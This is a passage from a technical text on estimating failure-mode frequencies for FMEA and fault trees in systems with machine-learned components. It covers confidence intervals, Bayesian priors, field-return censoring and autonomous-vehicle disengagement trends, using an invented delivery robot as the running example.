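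The method first converts the log into events, such as "standby engine goes from standby to down" or "temperature passes 70 °C". An event a is a candidate cause of a failure f if it occurs before f in the same case, within a chosen time limit, and makes f more likely. The method then compares cases with and without a while another candidate x is present:

ε = P(f | a and x) − P(f | not a and x)

It averages ε over the other candidates and keeps the causes whose average differs significantly from zero. Finally, it combines these causes into conditions using AND and OR, then selects the one with the highest average.

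For the invented robot's camera, with a lidar miss as x, ε is 18/18 − 0/82 = 1. The Mantel-Haenszel test makes the same comparison within strata, but the timestamps now add a direction. They do not rule out a common cause such as unlogged fog, which could affect the camera slightly before the lidar.

De Fazio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with three redundant pairs of components. The part above each pair failed only if both components failed, and the failure of any one of these three parts could cause the system to fail. Each pair also shared a sensor reading that could disable both components. Simulating 100 years produced 425 cases and more than a million log entries, which the program processed in about six minutes.

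The method found 97 per cent of the true causes, and 97 per cent of the causes it reported were real. It also learned 90 per cent of the logical conditions exactly. One incorrect condition included only one of two redundant components, which made that component a single point of failure. The shared sensor reading often made both components fail at the same moment, which is probably why the method treated the second as unnecessary. Another condition required a high sensor reading as well as the failure of both components, so it would miss a failure in which both wore out without a high reading.

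In a further 2,000 runs, De Fazio and colleagues added false entries at random times. The method still reported few false causes but missed more and more of the real ones. They did not vary the system's complexity, and they expect the computation required could grow steeply with the number of components and states.

### Checking the tree during operation

A system may behave abnormally long before there are enough failures to learn a new fault tree. In *Safety + AI*, Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues (2019) therefore start with a tree drawn by experts and check it against live data. They train a one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary around normal readings without examples of failure. When a new record falls outside the boundary, the program identifies the sensors responsible and the readings that correlate with them. It then checks whether the fault tree contains events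 that explain the anomaly.

They illustrate this with an aircraft fuel system with eight sensors, using invented data throughout:

- Fuel flow from the front tank drops. The tree already contains pump and valve failures that explain it.
- The fuel in the front tank cools from −20 °C to −65 °C and stops flowing. The tree has no event for fuel temperature, so the program recommends adding one.
- The central tank stops feeding the front tank, whose level falls too low. The tree contains the relevant events but still does not predict the low level, so the program recommends checking the gate. Changing an AND to an OR corrects it.

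The program checks only whether the relevant branch explains what is happening. It does not calculate how likely that branch is to cause a failure, and engineers still have to decide whether to change the tree. It also assumes that its first records are normal, so if a fault was present from the start, the program could learn it as normal behaviour.

For the invented robot, such a check might flag a foggy morning when both detectors report unusually few objects, even if the robot hits nothing. The engineers could then add fog to the fault tree before both detectors miss the same object for the first time.

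### What a system with learned components would have to log

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work on a system with machine-learned components. The tests used simulated or invented data, apart from the spacecraft testbed, and the components were conventional ones such as processors, buses, pumps and valves. To try the methods on the robot, its engineers would need more than the five-column table:

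| Record | Example from the invented robot | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each state | lidar blocked from 10.2 to 11.0 seconds | durations and repair times |
| Standby states and handovers | backup planner starts, then takes control | spare and priority gates |
| Time of capture and time of output | camera image at 4.00 seconds, detection at 4.18 | separates late outputs from missing ones |
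| Conditions over time | visibility, light, computer temperature | common causes |
| Restarts and software versions | planner restarts with new software | separates a recovery from a changed component |
| Regular "still running" signals | one every tenth of a second | separates a quiet component from a gap in the log |
| Case number | one per obstacle encounter | process mining |

The difference between the clocks also has to be smaller than the time between the events they record. In the 2026 simulator, a failure took one second to reach the next level, so the order of events was always clear. If the robot's planner responds 30 milliseconds after a camera output but the planner's clock runs 50 milliseconds behind the camera's, the log will show the response before the output.

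Reviewers still have to add missed obstacles to the log afterwards, because several perception modules can pass on such an error without any of them reporting a fault. Each entry needs the time the obstacle came into view. If reviewers entered the time they noticed the miss instead, the log would place it after the collision it helped to cause.

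## Estimating how often each failure mode occurs

The invented delivery robot's engineers had to write "unknown" for the frequency of all three failure modes in their original FMEA. Their log of 10,000 obstacle encounters now contains 200 camera misses, 100 lidar misses and five late planner reactions. Dividing by 10,000 gives estimated frequencies of 2, 1 and 0.05 per cent. But the last estimate comes from only five events, and another 10,000 encounters in the same conditions could easily produce two or nine. The frequency column therefore also needs to show how far the true frequency might be from each estimate.

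### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Some components act only when needed and can fail each time. If each of n demands fails independently with the same probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Others work continuously and can fail at any moment. If their failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the number in T hours or miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. For the BMW system, Werling and colleagues use the binomial model for failures to detect an object blocking the lane and the Poisson model for failures to keep in lane.

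Analysts have to decide what counts as one demand. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned motion or intervenes. They count each decision as one demand, rather than each camera image or lidar sweep behind it. They note that even these decisions are often linked from one to the next, so independence is at best an approximation.

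Confusing the two kinds of frequency can produce very large errors. In *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) estimated an hourly failure rate for pedestrian detection from a published test of a combined lidar and camera system. The system was 99.16 per cent accurate over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds of video. They treated 99.16 per cent as the probability of getting through the whole 267 seconds without a failure, which gives 0.114 failures per hour. But if 0.84 per cent of the frames were wrong, there were about 67 wrong frames, or roughly 900 per hour. Wrong frames tend to come in runs, so the number of missed pedestrians would be lower, but it can't be calculated from the accuracy alone. Richter and colleagues call their figure an upper bound, but it is not one if the accuracy refers to frames.

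Converting a failure probability per demand into an hourly failure rate requires the number of demands per hour. If the example robot meets ten obstacles an hour, a miss probability of 2 per cent means one camera miss every five hours on average. On a street with forty obstacles an hour, the same miss probability means four misses every five hours.

Because a count without exposure gives no rate, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use incident narratives only to classify causes. They show how much exposure matters with disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019:

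| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times as high.

### From a count to an interval

A 95 per cent interval contains the failure probabilities that are reasonably compatible with the count. For the late planner, with five failures in 10,000 encounters, the interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 per 10,000, a factor of seven. If the true probability were at the lower limit, five or more failures would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time; if it were at the upper limit, five or fewer would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. The camera's 200 misses give a proportionally much narrower interval, from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

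When failures are rare, the binomial and Poisson models give almost the same limits, so one table serves for both. Dividing the limits by the exposure gives the interval for the frequency:

| Failures observed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 30.9 |
| 100 | 81 | 122 |

The width of the interval around an estimated failure rate, relative to the estimate, depends on the number of failures. Two failures in a million miles give the same relative width as two failures in a thousand miles. This is awkward for safety engineers, because the better a component works, the less precisely they know its failure rate in relative terms.

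The limits are also too narrow if failures cluster. The dispersion column in the table of disengagements measures this by comparing how much the monthly counts vary around the fitted trend with how much they would vary under the Poisson model, for which the value is about 1. Pony AI's value of 2.99 means that its interval should be √2.99, or about 1.7, times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Treating its 43 disengagements as independent gives a range of roughly 0.17 to 0.30 per 1,000 miles, and allowing for clustering widens the range to roughly 0.13 to 0.38. Pan and colleagues point out that the correction doesn't explain the extra variation, which might come from changes in the fleet or the mix of routes.

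### When nothing has failed

If a component has never failed, the simple ratio is zero however long the test was. An upper bound is more informative. The probability of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure probability is therefore at most three divided by the number of demands. The same rule gives a rate of at most 3 / T after T hours without a failure.

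The robot's log has no encounter in which a late planner coincided with a sensor miss. By this rule, the two could still coincide in up to three of every 10,000 encounters. If they were independent, they would coincide in only about one in 70,000, so it is not surprising that the log has no such encounter, and we can learn little from the log about what would happen in one.

Werling and colleagues give an example in which 2,000 hours of driving produce no lane-keeping failure. They chose the numbers for clarity, not to describe BMW's actual system. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is at most 3 / 2,000 per hour, or one failure in 667 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the system meets their example target for supervised driving, one failure in 1,000 hours, would take 3,000 hours without a failure.

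Requirements for electrical parts are far stricter. Kimmerle, Dvorsky and Liess (2025), in *Failure Rates from Data of Field Returns*, study splices, cables and fuses for automated cars, where a suitable target is around one failure in a billion hours (1 FIT). Demonstrating that rate at 95 per cent confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 parts followed for a year. A car maker can collect that much data on a fuse it fits to every vehicle, but a perception system that changes with each software update may never accumulate so many hours in one version.

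### The Bayesian estimate

Analysts often need a single best estimate as well as a cautious upper bound. Werling and colleagues advise against carelessly using the simple ratio in further calculations because it does not include the uncertainty in the estimate. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior distribution describing which failure probabilities were plausible before the test and updates it with the results.

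For k failures, the convenient priors are the beta distribution for probabilities and the gamma distribution for rates:

| | Per demand | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | k / n | k / T |
| Prior | beta with parameters a and b | gamma with parameters a and b |
| Bayesian estimate | (a + k) / (a + b + n) | (a + k) / (b + T) |
| Estimate with a flat prior | (k + 1) / (n + 2) | (k + 1) / T |

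A beta prior has the same effect as adding *a* failures and *b* successes to the data, and a gamma prior has the same effect as adding *a* failures in *b* hours. The flat priors in the last row treat all values as equally plausible before any data are observed.

In another illustrative example, engineers re-enact a rare hazard 1,000 times on a test track, and three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The flat prior gives estimated failure probabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, whereas the simple ratio of misses to trials would give zero for the first sensor.

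For the 2,000 hours of lane-keeping, the Bayesian estimate is (0 + 1) / 2,000, or one failure in 2,000 hours. This is the mean of the updated distribution. The upper bound is three times higher because it is the value below which 95 per cent of the same distribution lies. The distribution also gives an 86 per cent probability that the true rate is below one in 1,000 hours.

For the robot's planner, the estimate is 6 / 10,002, or 6.0 late reactions per 10,000 encounters, with an interval of 2.2 to 11.7. Because five failures are on record, the flat prior raises the estimate only slightly, from 5 to 6 per 10,000.

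### Splitting a component's failures among its modes

An FMEA has a separate row for each failure mode. If the log records the mode of every failure, engineers can estimate each mode's frequency from its count. Often they know the total number of failures from the full log but have closely examined only a sample. They then need to estimate each mode's share of the total, which is α in the criticality formula of the US military standard.

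Suppose the robot's engineers pick 50 of the 200 camera misses at random and review the video. In 30 the detector reported the obstacle too late, in 18 it never did, and in two it placed the obstacle outside the robot's path. A multinomial distribution extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. If the true shares are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of these counts is

50! / (30! × 18! × 2!) × s₁³⁰ × s₂¹⁸ × s₃²

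With a flat prior, the estimated share of a mode is (its count + 1) / (failures reviewed + number of modes). Multiplying by the camera's overall 200 misses per 10,000 encounters gives a frequency for each row of the FMEA:

| Form of camera miss (invented) | Reviewed misses | Estimated share | Per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported too late | 30 | 31/53 = 58% | 117 |
| Never reported | 18 | 19/53 = 36% | 72 |
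| Reported outside the robot's path | 2 | 3/53 = 6% | 11 |

The camera's overall miss rate is known to within about 15 per cent, but the frequency in the last row is much less certain. Two cases in 50 are compatible with a share of 0.5 to 14 per cent, or 1 to 27 misses per 10,000 encounters. The flat prior also adds one imaginary failure to every mode, so dividing a component's failures into many rare modes inflates the combined share of those modes.

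Published tables seldom show this uncertainty. Richter and colleagues sorted 2,629 Californian disengagements from December 2020 to November 2021 by the function involved. Object detection accounted for 708, or 2.15 × 10⁻³ per hour, and satellite positioning (GPS) for one, or 3.03 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The paper gives both rates to three significant figures. The first is accurate to within about 8 per cent if the events were independent, but the interval for the second runs from 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a factor of more than 200. Both rates also depend on converting kilometres to hours. The figures imply an average speed of 20 km/h, and at 40 km/h every rate in the table would double.

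Some logs record that a component failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a safety monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. Two are false positives, where it intervenes needlessly, and two are false negatives, where it allows a dangerous motion. If the log recorded only "four failures", the number of false negatives could be anywhere from zero to four.

Salako and Muhammad found that logs that don't record failure modes could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference. In this method, the assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the monitor meets its accuracy target. The method then considers every prior compatible with those beliefs, rather than just one, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the data. For an FMEA, recording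 the mode at the time of the failure is therefore more useful than trying to correct for its absence later.

### Turning frequencies into occurrence ratings

The usual occurrence rating from 1 to 10 cannot record an interval. Suppose the robot's engineers use a scale, invented for this example, with two steps for every factor of ten. A frequency of 1 to 3 per 10,000 gets a rating of 4, 3 to 10 gets a 5, 10 to 30 gets a 6, 30 to 100 gets a 7, and 100 to 300 gets an 8. The engineers also add a fourth mode, not yet observed, in which the planner never sends a brake command.

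| Failure mode | Failures in 10,000 | 95% limits per 10,000 | Rating from the simple ratio | Ratings within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the obstacle | 200 | 173–229 | 8 | 8 |
| Lidar misses the obstacle | 100 | 81–122 | 8 | 7–8 |
| Planner reacts late | 5 | 1.6–11.7 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Planner sends no brake command | 0 | 0–3.0 | 1 | 1–4 |

The simple ratio would give the fourth mode the lowest rating, but the data from 10,000 encounters are also consistent with a rating of 4. After 100 encounters without a failure, the data would be consistent with any rating from 1 to 8.

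The engineers could show the uncertainty by writing the range next to the rating, along with the count and the exposure. For modes with severe effects, they could use the highest rating in that range. The planner is the robot's single point of failure, so its late reactions would get a 6. The drawback is that rarely tested modes would move up the list along with frequent ones. The engineers could use the count to tell which of these modes to test further before redesigning anything.

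Coarser scales have the same problem. The late planner caused five of the robot's 23 failures, or 22 per cent, just above the 20 per cent threshold for level A in the military standard. But the interval for that share runs from 7 to 44 per cent, so it also covers level B (10 to 20 per cent) and part of level C (1 to 10 per cent).

### Borrowing from experts and other systems

When few failures are on record, engineers can use a more informative prior. *Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2024), a review for reliability engineers, describes how to build one from a simulation or an earlier experiment. The analyst takes the estimate of the failure probability from that source and decides how many real tests it should count as. This number is the effective sample size.

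Suppose a simulation of the invented robot predicts 20 late planner reactions per 10,000 encounters. If the engineers give it the weight of 500 real encounters, it contributes one failure to the prior, and their estimate after the field data is 6.7 per 10,000. If they give it the weight of 5,000, it contributes ten failures, and the estimate rises to 10.7, about twice the observed frequency. The field data can't determine which weight is right, but they do show that the simulation is wrong about these encounters. If the true frequency were 20 per 10,000, the chance of seeing five or fewer late reactions would be less than 1 in 10,000. Combining the two figures hides this conflict, so it is worth checking for one first.

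Published reliability studies use widely different priors. Botts lists three, with average failure probabilities of 25, 10 and 1.8 per cent. If a component passed all of its 100 tests, the three priors would give estimates of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 per cent. With the planner's five failures in 10,000 encounters, all three estimates would lie between 5.5 and 6.0 per 10,000. The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, which is also when engineers most want to use one.

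Failure-rate databases offer another source. Ortiz, Ruiz-Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities*, combine several of them for the particle accelerator of a planned fusion materials laboratory. A panel of experts first scores each record from 1 to 10 for how closely the part's design, operating conditions and pattern of use match the target, and discards records below a threshold. Each remaining record becomes a gamma distribution. The method then replaces the weighted mixture of these distributions with a single gamma distribution. In the simpler of two versions, this has the same mean μ and variance σ² as the mixture:

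μ = Σ wᵢ μᵢ

σ² = Σ wᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of record i. The variance formula includes both the disagreement between records and the uncertainty within each, so conflicting sources produce a wider distribution.

In simulations, the method recovered the true distribution well when all the records came from similar parts. When Ortiz and colleagues mixed three unsuitable records with five good ones, the estimated mean failure rate was about a fifth too high, but the same three made almost no difference when mixed with 500 good records. Engineers of new machines usually have only a handful of records, so a few unsuitable ones can greatly distort their estimates.

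The real data contain a more extreme case. Four records for radio-frequency amplifiers give average rates from 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.9 × 10⁻² failures per hour, a factor of about 11,000. With equal weights, the combined mean is 0.013 per hour, or one failure every 77 hours, while two of the four records give rates closer to one failure in 200,000 hours. The combined mean doesn't describe any of the amplifiers, and almost all of it comes from the highest record. That record gave only a mean, so the method uses an assumed uncertainty for it.

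Ortiz and colleagues combined different failure modes of the same component because they had so few records, and they advise separating the modes when there are enough data. Combining them would not work for an FMEA, which has to assess each failure mode separately.

Reusing published figures can also obscure where they came from. Richter and colleagues traced the probabilities that Bhavsar and colleagues had used in a 2017 fault tree for self-driving cars. The radar value came from a 1954 publication, and the lidar and camera values were arbitrary, according to their source. Häring and colleagues later converted those probabilities into hourly rates by assuming they covered ten years. They were demonstrating a method and did not need accurate values, but anyone who copied the rates could mistake them for measurements.

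For the invented robot, the best source to borrow from is probably another robot with the same detector on similar streets.

### What field returns leave out

Manufacturers of mass-produced parts learn about failures from the parts that customers and garages send back. To calculate a rate, they also have to count the parts that are still working. Statisticians call these parts censored, because their eventual failure times are unknown. The estimate is

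λ = X / (t₁ + … + t_X + (N − X) × T)

where X of N parts have failed, at times t₁ to t_X, and the rest have survived the whole period T. Suppose a manufacturer follows 1,000 lidars for 5,000 hours each, and ten fail after 2,000 hours on average. The ten failed lidars contribute 20,000 hours and the 990 survivors 4.95 million, so the rate is about two failures per million hours. An analyst who looked only at the returned lidars would find ten failures in 20,000 hours, a rate about 250 times too high.

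The hours used to calculate a failure rate may be uncertain. Kimmerle and colleagues count calendar hours because a cable or splice ages even when the car is parked. A detector's software does not age, and it can miss an obstacle only while running. If a robot works eight hours a day, dividing its software failures by calendar hours gives only a third of the failure rate during operation. A manufacturer that knows only the date of sale has to guess how much its customers use the product, and any error in that guess directly affects the rate.

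Some failures are never reported to the manufacturer, so the estimated rate is too low. Kimmerle and colleagues correct for this with "dark figures", percentages for failures that nobody reports and for parts that the manufacturer can no longer trace. If owners reported only half of the lidar failures, the true rate would be about four per million hours. If the manufacturer had also lost track of a fifth of the lidars, its real exposure would be smaller and the rate would rise to five. The upper bound after zero failures needs the same correction, and it doubles from 3 / T to 6 / T if only half of all failures are reported.

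These percentages are hard to measure, and they differ between companies. On its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. Makers of driver-assistance systems that don't transmit such data may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Comparing reported rates could therefore favour companies that collect less data from their cars.

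Kimmerle and colleagues found that, for a welded splice, a standard handbook gave a higher failure rate than field data, and long laboratory tests gave a lower one. They recommend using several sources and designing for the highest rate. That is sensible for setting a safety margin, but less so for ranking failure modes, since a part could rank higher just because its handbook gives more conservative estimates.

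The method covers random failures and assumes that good quality management prevents systematic ones. For the robot, it could estimate how often lidars break but not how often the robot misses obstacles. After a collision, the owner might send the camera back, and a technician would find no defect. If the manufacturer counted only confirmed defects, its failure data would leave out the missed obstacle.

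## Frequencies that change with software updates and operating conditions

The intervals around the invented robot's failure frequencies assume that each failure mode has one fixed probability. This can be nearly true of a fuse or a relay for years, but it is rarely true of a learned component, because developers keep changing the software and weather, traffic and routes differ between the trial and later service. The estimate of 1.6 to 11.7 late planner reactions per 10,000 encounters therefore applies only to the software version and the mix of conditions in the log.

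### Updates that repair some failures and add others

Pan and colleagues count every software change as a repair. They advise engineers to document each change and retest whatever it affects, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid. When the failure rate falls over a series of repairs, engineers call it reliability growth. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that repairs don't guarantee growth, since bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs and occasionally make a system less reliable.

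An update can also improve a component while making the system less safe. Suppose a new version of the invented robot's camera software removes 150 of the 182 camera misses where the lidar detected the obstacle, but adds ten in fog, where the lidar misses the obstacle too. Camera misses fall from 200 to 60 per 10,000 encounters, while misses by both sensors rise from 18 to 28. An engineer who tracked only the camera's row in the FMEA would record a large improvement and overlook this rise.

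*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which further training of a neural network could reduce the share of crashes that a separate safety monitor prevented. The researchers saved the network at successive stages of its training and had each version drive the same scenarios until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded drives with a lidar-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before a crash. Further training could even make the network safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe, because the remaining hazards were ones the monitor handled badly. The versions tested were at an early stage of training, so the experiment shows that this effect is possible but not that it is common in mature vehicles.

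### Modelling a rate that changes over time

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, replaced the constant rate with one that can change from day to day. They studied disengagements, which are only a rough proxy for failures. For car i on day t, their model is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles. The baseline λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements expected per 1,000 miles on that day, and it is the same for every car in the fleet. If the baseline is 0.1 and a car drives 50 miles, the expected number of disengagements for that car that day is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This is a recurrent-event model, meaning the same car can have a disengagement many times.

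Hong and colleagues compared three standard software reliability curves with a more flexible one to find out how the baseline changed. The formulas in the table give the expected number of disengagements by day t for a car that drives 1,000 miles every day. The θs are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Expected total by day t | How the rate can change |
|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ₁) × log(1 + θ₁θ₂t) | falls ever more slowly; the total has no limit |
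| Gompertz | θ₁ × θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₁θ₃ | can rise before it falls; the total levels off |
| Weibull | θ₁ × (1 − exp(−θ₂ × t^θ₃)) | can rise before it falls; the total levels off at θ₁ |
| Monotonic spline | a weighted sum of smooth rising curves | can rise and fall several times |

The assumption that the total levels off suits software with a limited number of faults that engineers remove one by one, but it suits a learned component less well if each update can add new faults. The spline does not make this assumption, but it needs more data because it has more constants to estimate.

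Hong and colleagues fitted the curves to reports from four companies testing in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra constant, so lower is better. For Waymo, the three standard curves scored within one point of each other, and the spline scored 13 points lower. For Pony AI, the spline scored 19 points lower than the best standard curve. For Cruise and Zoox, the spline had little or no advantage.

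According to the best standard curves, disengagements per 1,000 miles fell from near 0.1 to about 0.05 at Waymo, from 0.2 to 0.05 at Cruise, and from 10 to 0.1 at Pony AI. At Zoox they stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's hundredfold improvement depends heavily on two cars that had all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days. They drove only about ten miles a day, so a handful of disengagements produced a very high initial rate.

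### The 2026 reanalysis of four historical fleets

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues published a simpler analysis of the same 479 disengagements, using files from the data repository that Zheng and colleagues set up. They added up each company's disengagements by month and assumed that the rate changes by a constant percentage from one month to the next:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

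A negative β means the rate is falling. The last column of the table below converts β and its standard error into a 95 per cent interval. The standard errors allow for overdispersion, meaning monthly counts that vary more than the Poisson model predicts.

| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Dispersion | Change per month | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
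| Cruise | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved by more than chance would explain, but the evidence that Waymo improved is weaker. Waymo's β is −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 under the plain Poisson model, so it is 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Adjusting for Waymo's dispersion of 2.03 raises the standard error to 0.016, which leaves the estimate only 1.3 standard errors from zero. If Waymo's true rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong in either direction would appear about one time in five.

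Waymo's rate may still have changed. The estimated fall of 2.1 per cent a month adds up to 40 per cent over 24 months, with an interval running from a fall of about 70 per cent to a rise of nearly 30 per cent. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep monitoring than to report progress. Hong and colleagues had counted Waymo among the improving companies, but their model allows only Poisson variation around the curve.

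The extra variation at Waymo and Pony AI may come from disengagement rates that rose and fell within the two years, as they would if updates or routes changed. Hong and colleagues found no sign that some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others, and these two companies, the ones with high dispersion, are also the two for which the spline fitted much better than any standard curve. Neither research team could check this explanation, because the data do not include the test environment or the driving speed.

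All four fleets are historical. The records end in November 2019 and can't show how any of these companies' vehicles perform in 2026.

### Different failure modes can follow different trends

The overall failure rate can fall while the rate of one failure mode stays the same or rises. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) separates disengagements by cause for Waymo test cars that had a driver on board and entered service between April 2019 and November 2022.

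Disengagements blamed on software occurred only between January 2021 and April 2022. Among cars that entered service around that time, the rate rose and then fell significantly after about six months. The power law, a standard growth curve, fitted poorly because it can only rise or only fall, so Jäger and colleagues made no forecast from it.

Disengagements attributed to perception failures, such as a camera or lidar not detecting an object accurately, showed no such improvement. After about 100 days in service, they settled at a nearly constant rate of one per car every four years. When measured by distance instead of time, the rate increased, especially beyond 18,000 miles. Jäger and colleagues had no information on software versions, so they had to assume that all the cars in their software analysis received the same updates. Without version information, an analyst cannot tell whether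 an update, a change of route or something else caused the rate to rise or fall.

For an FMEA, this means fitting a separate trend to each failure mode where there are enough events. Zheng and colleagues give an extension of the recurrent-event model that can also include the software version and the operating conditions:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …)

Each z describes a circumstance (for example, z is 1 in fog and 0 otherwise), and exp(β) is the factor by which that circumstance multiplies the rate. The invented robot's camera misses 24 per cent of obstacles in fog and 0.84 per cent otherwise, so the factor for fog is about 28. If the engineers left fog out of the model, the extra misses in a foggy month would look like the effect of a bad update.

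### Reweighting for a new mix of conditions

Suppose the invented robot moves from its trial area, where 5 per cent of encounters happen in fog, to a coastal town where 20 per cent do. The software is the same, but its overall failure frequency will change. As long as the engineers know the failure probability in each condition, they can calculate the new frequency as a weighted sum:

P(failure) = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

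Here wᵢ is the share of encounters in condition i, and qᵢ is the probability of failure in that condition.

| | Probability in fog | Probability without fog | Per 10,000 with 5% fog | Per 10,000 with 20% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 24% | 0.84% | 200 | 547 |
| Lidar misses | 15% | 0.26% | 100 | 321 |
| Both miss | 3.6% | none observed | 18 | 72 |

Joint misses become four times as frequent because all of them occurred in fog. Camera misses increase less than threefold because some of them happen in clear weather. Reweighting the planner's five late reactions requires knowing how many occurred in fog. If fog doesn't affect the planner, the robot's total failures rise from 23 to 77 per 10,000 encounters.

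The same formula corrects for a trial in which engineers sought out bad weather. If only 1 per cent of encounters in service were in fog, the expected number of joint misses would be 3.6 per 10,000. Engineers can therefore oversample dangerous conditions to measure failure rates in them more precisely, provided they record the conditions and reweight the results afterwards.

Reweighted estimates still carry the uncertainty in the original counts. Eighteen joint misses in 500 foggy encounters are compatible with a joint-miss probability of about 2.2 to 5.6 per cent in fog, which gives 43 to 113 joint misses per 10,000 encounters in the coastal town. Most of this uncertainty comes from conditions that are rare in the trial but common in service, so these are usually the best ones to test further.

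The method also assumes that each qᵢ stays the same. Salako and colleagues use the weighted sum to compare a test environment with real operation, and they require the mix of situations within each type to be identical in both. If fog on the coast is denser than the fog in the trial, or comes at night, the 3.6 per cent would be wrong for the new town. Splitting "fog" into light and dense, by day and by night, would help, but each of the four groups would have only a few of the 18 joint misses.

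Reweighting cannot supply the failure probability for a condition the trial never included. Suppose 2 per cent of encounters in the new town are in snow and the log contains no encounters in snow. The joint-miss probability in snow could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, which adds between 0 and 200 joint misses per 10,000 encounters. That range is wider than the whole estimate for fog. The engineers can test in snow or keep the robot indoors when it snows, but they should not use the average from other weather as the estimate for snow.

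The share of driving done in each road condition may also be uncertain. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, updates both the shares and the accident probabilities as new miles come in. In his invented example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst of five road conditions. The expected share of that condition rises from 10 per cent in the prior to 23 per cent. The accident probability in each condition falls slightly, but the expected overall probability rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 per 1,000 miles because more of the driving is now expected to be on the worst roads. A model that treats all miles alike would have shown a lower accident probability.

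That result depends on the 500 miles being typical of future driving. If engineers had chosen the routes for testing, the miles would reflect their test plan rather than the roads customers use. For the robot, weather records and field logs would be a better source for the shares than the trial.

### How much old evidence counts after an update

After an update, engineers have plenty of data on the old version but almost none on the new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the same software version. Reliability growth curves describe an overall trend, and reliability can drop at any update, so every version needs some road testing of its own. For learned components, using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible because nobody can explain what changed inside the network.

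IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues cite this standard and consider such rules too severe. In their view, a small change can drastically reduce reliability but seldom does, so evidence from before the change is still relevant, but less so. It is hard to decide how much less relevant it is.

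One answer uses conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest confidence compatible with a few stated beliefs. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, add a belief called unconditional improvement: however safe the old version really was, the new one is at least as safe with probability φ. They show that as failure-free experience with the old version grows without limit, the confidence that the new version meets a required failure probability p approaches

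φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of demands the new version has handled without failure, and ε is a stricter target the developers were aiming for. If n is zero, the formula reduces to φ. Even unlimited success with the old version cannot make an engineer more confident in the new version than in the update itself.

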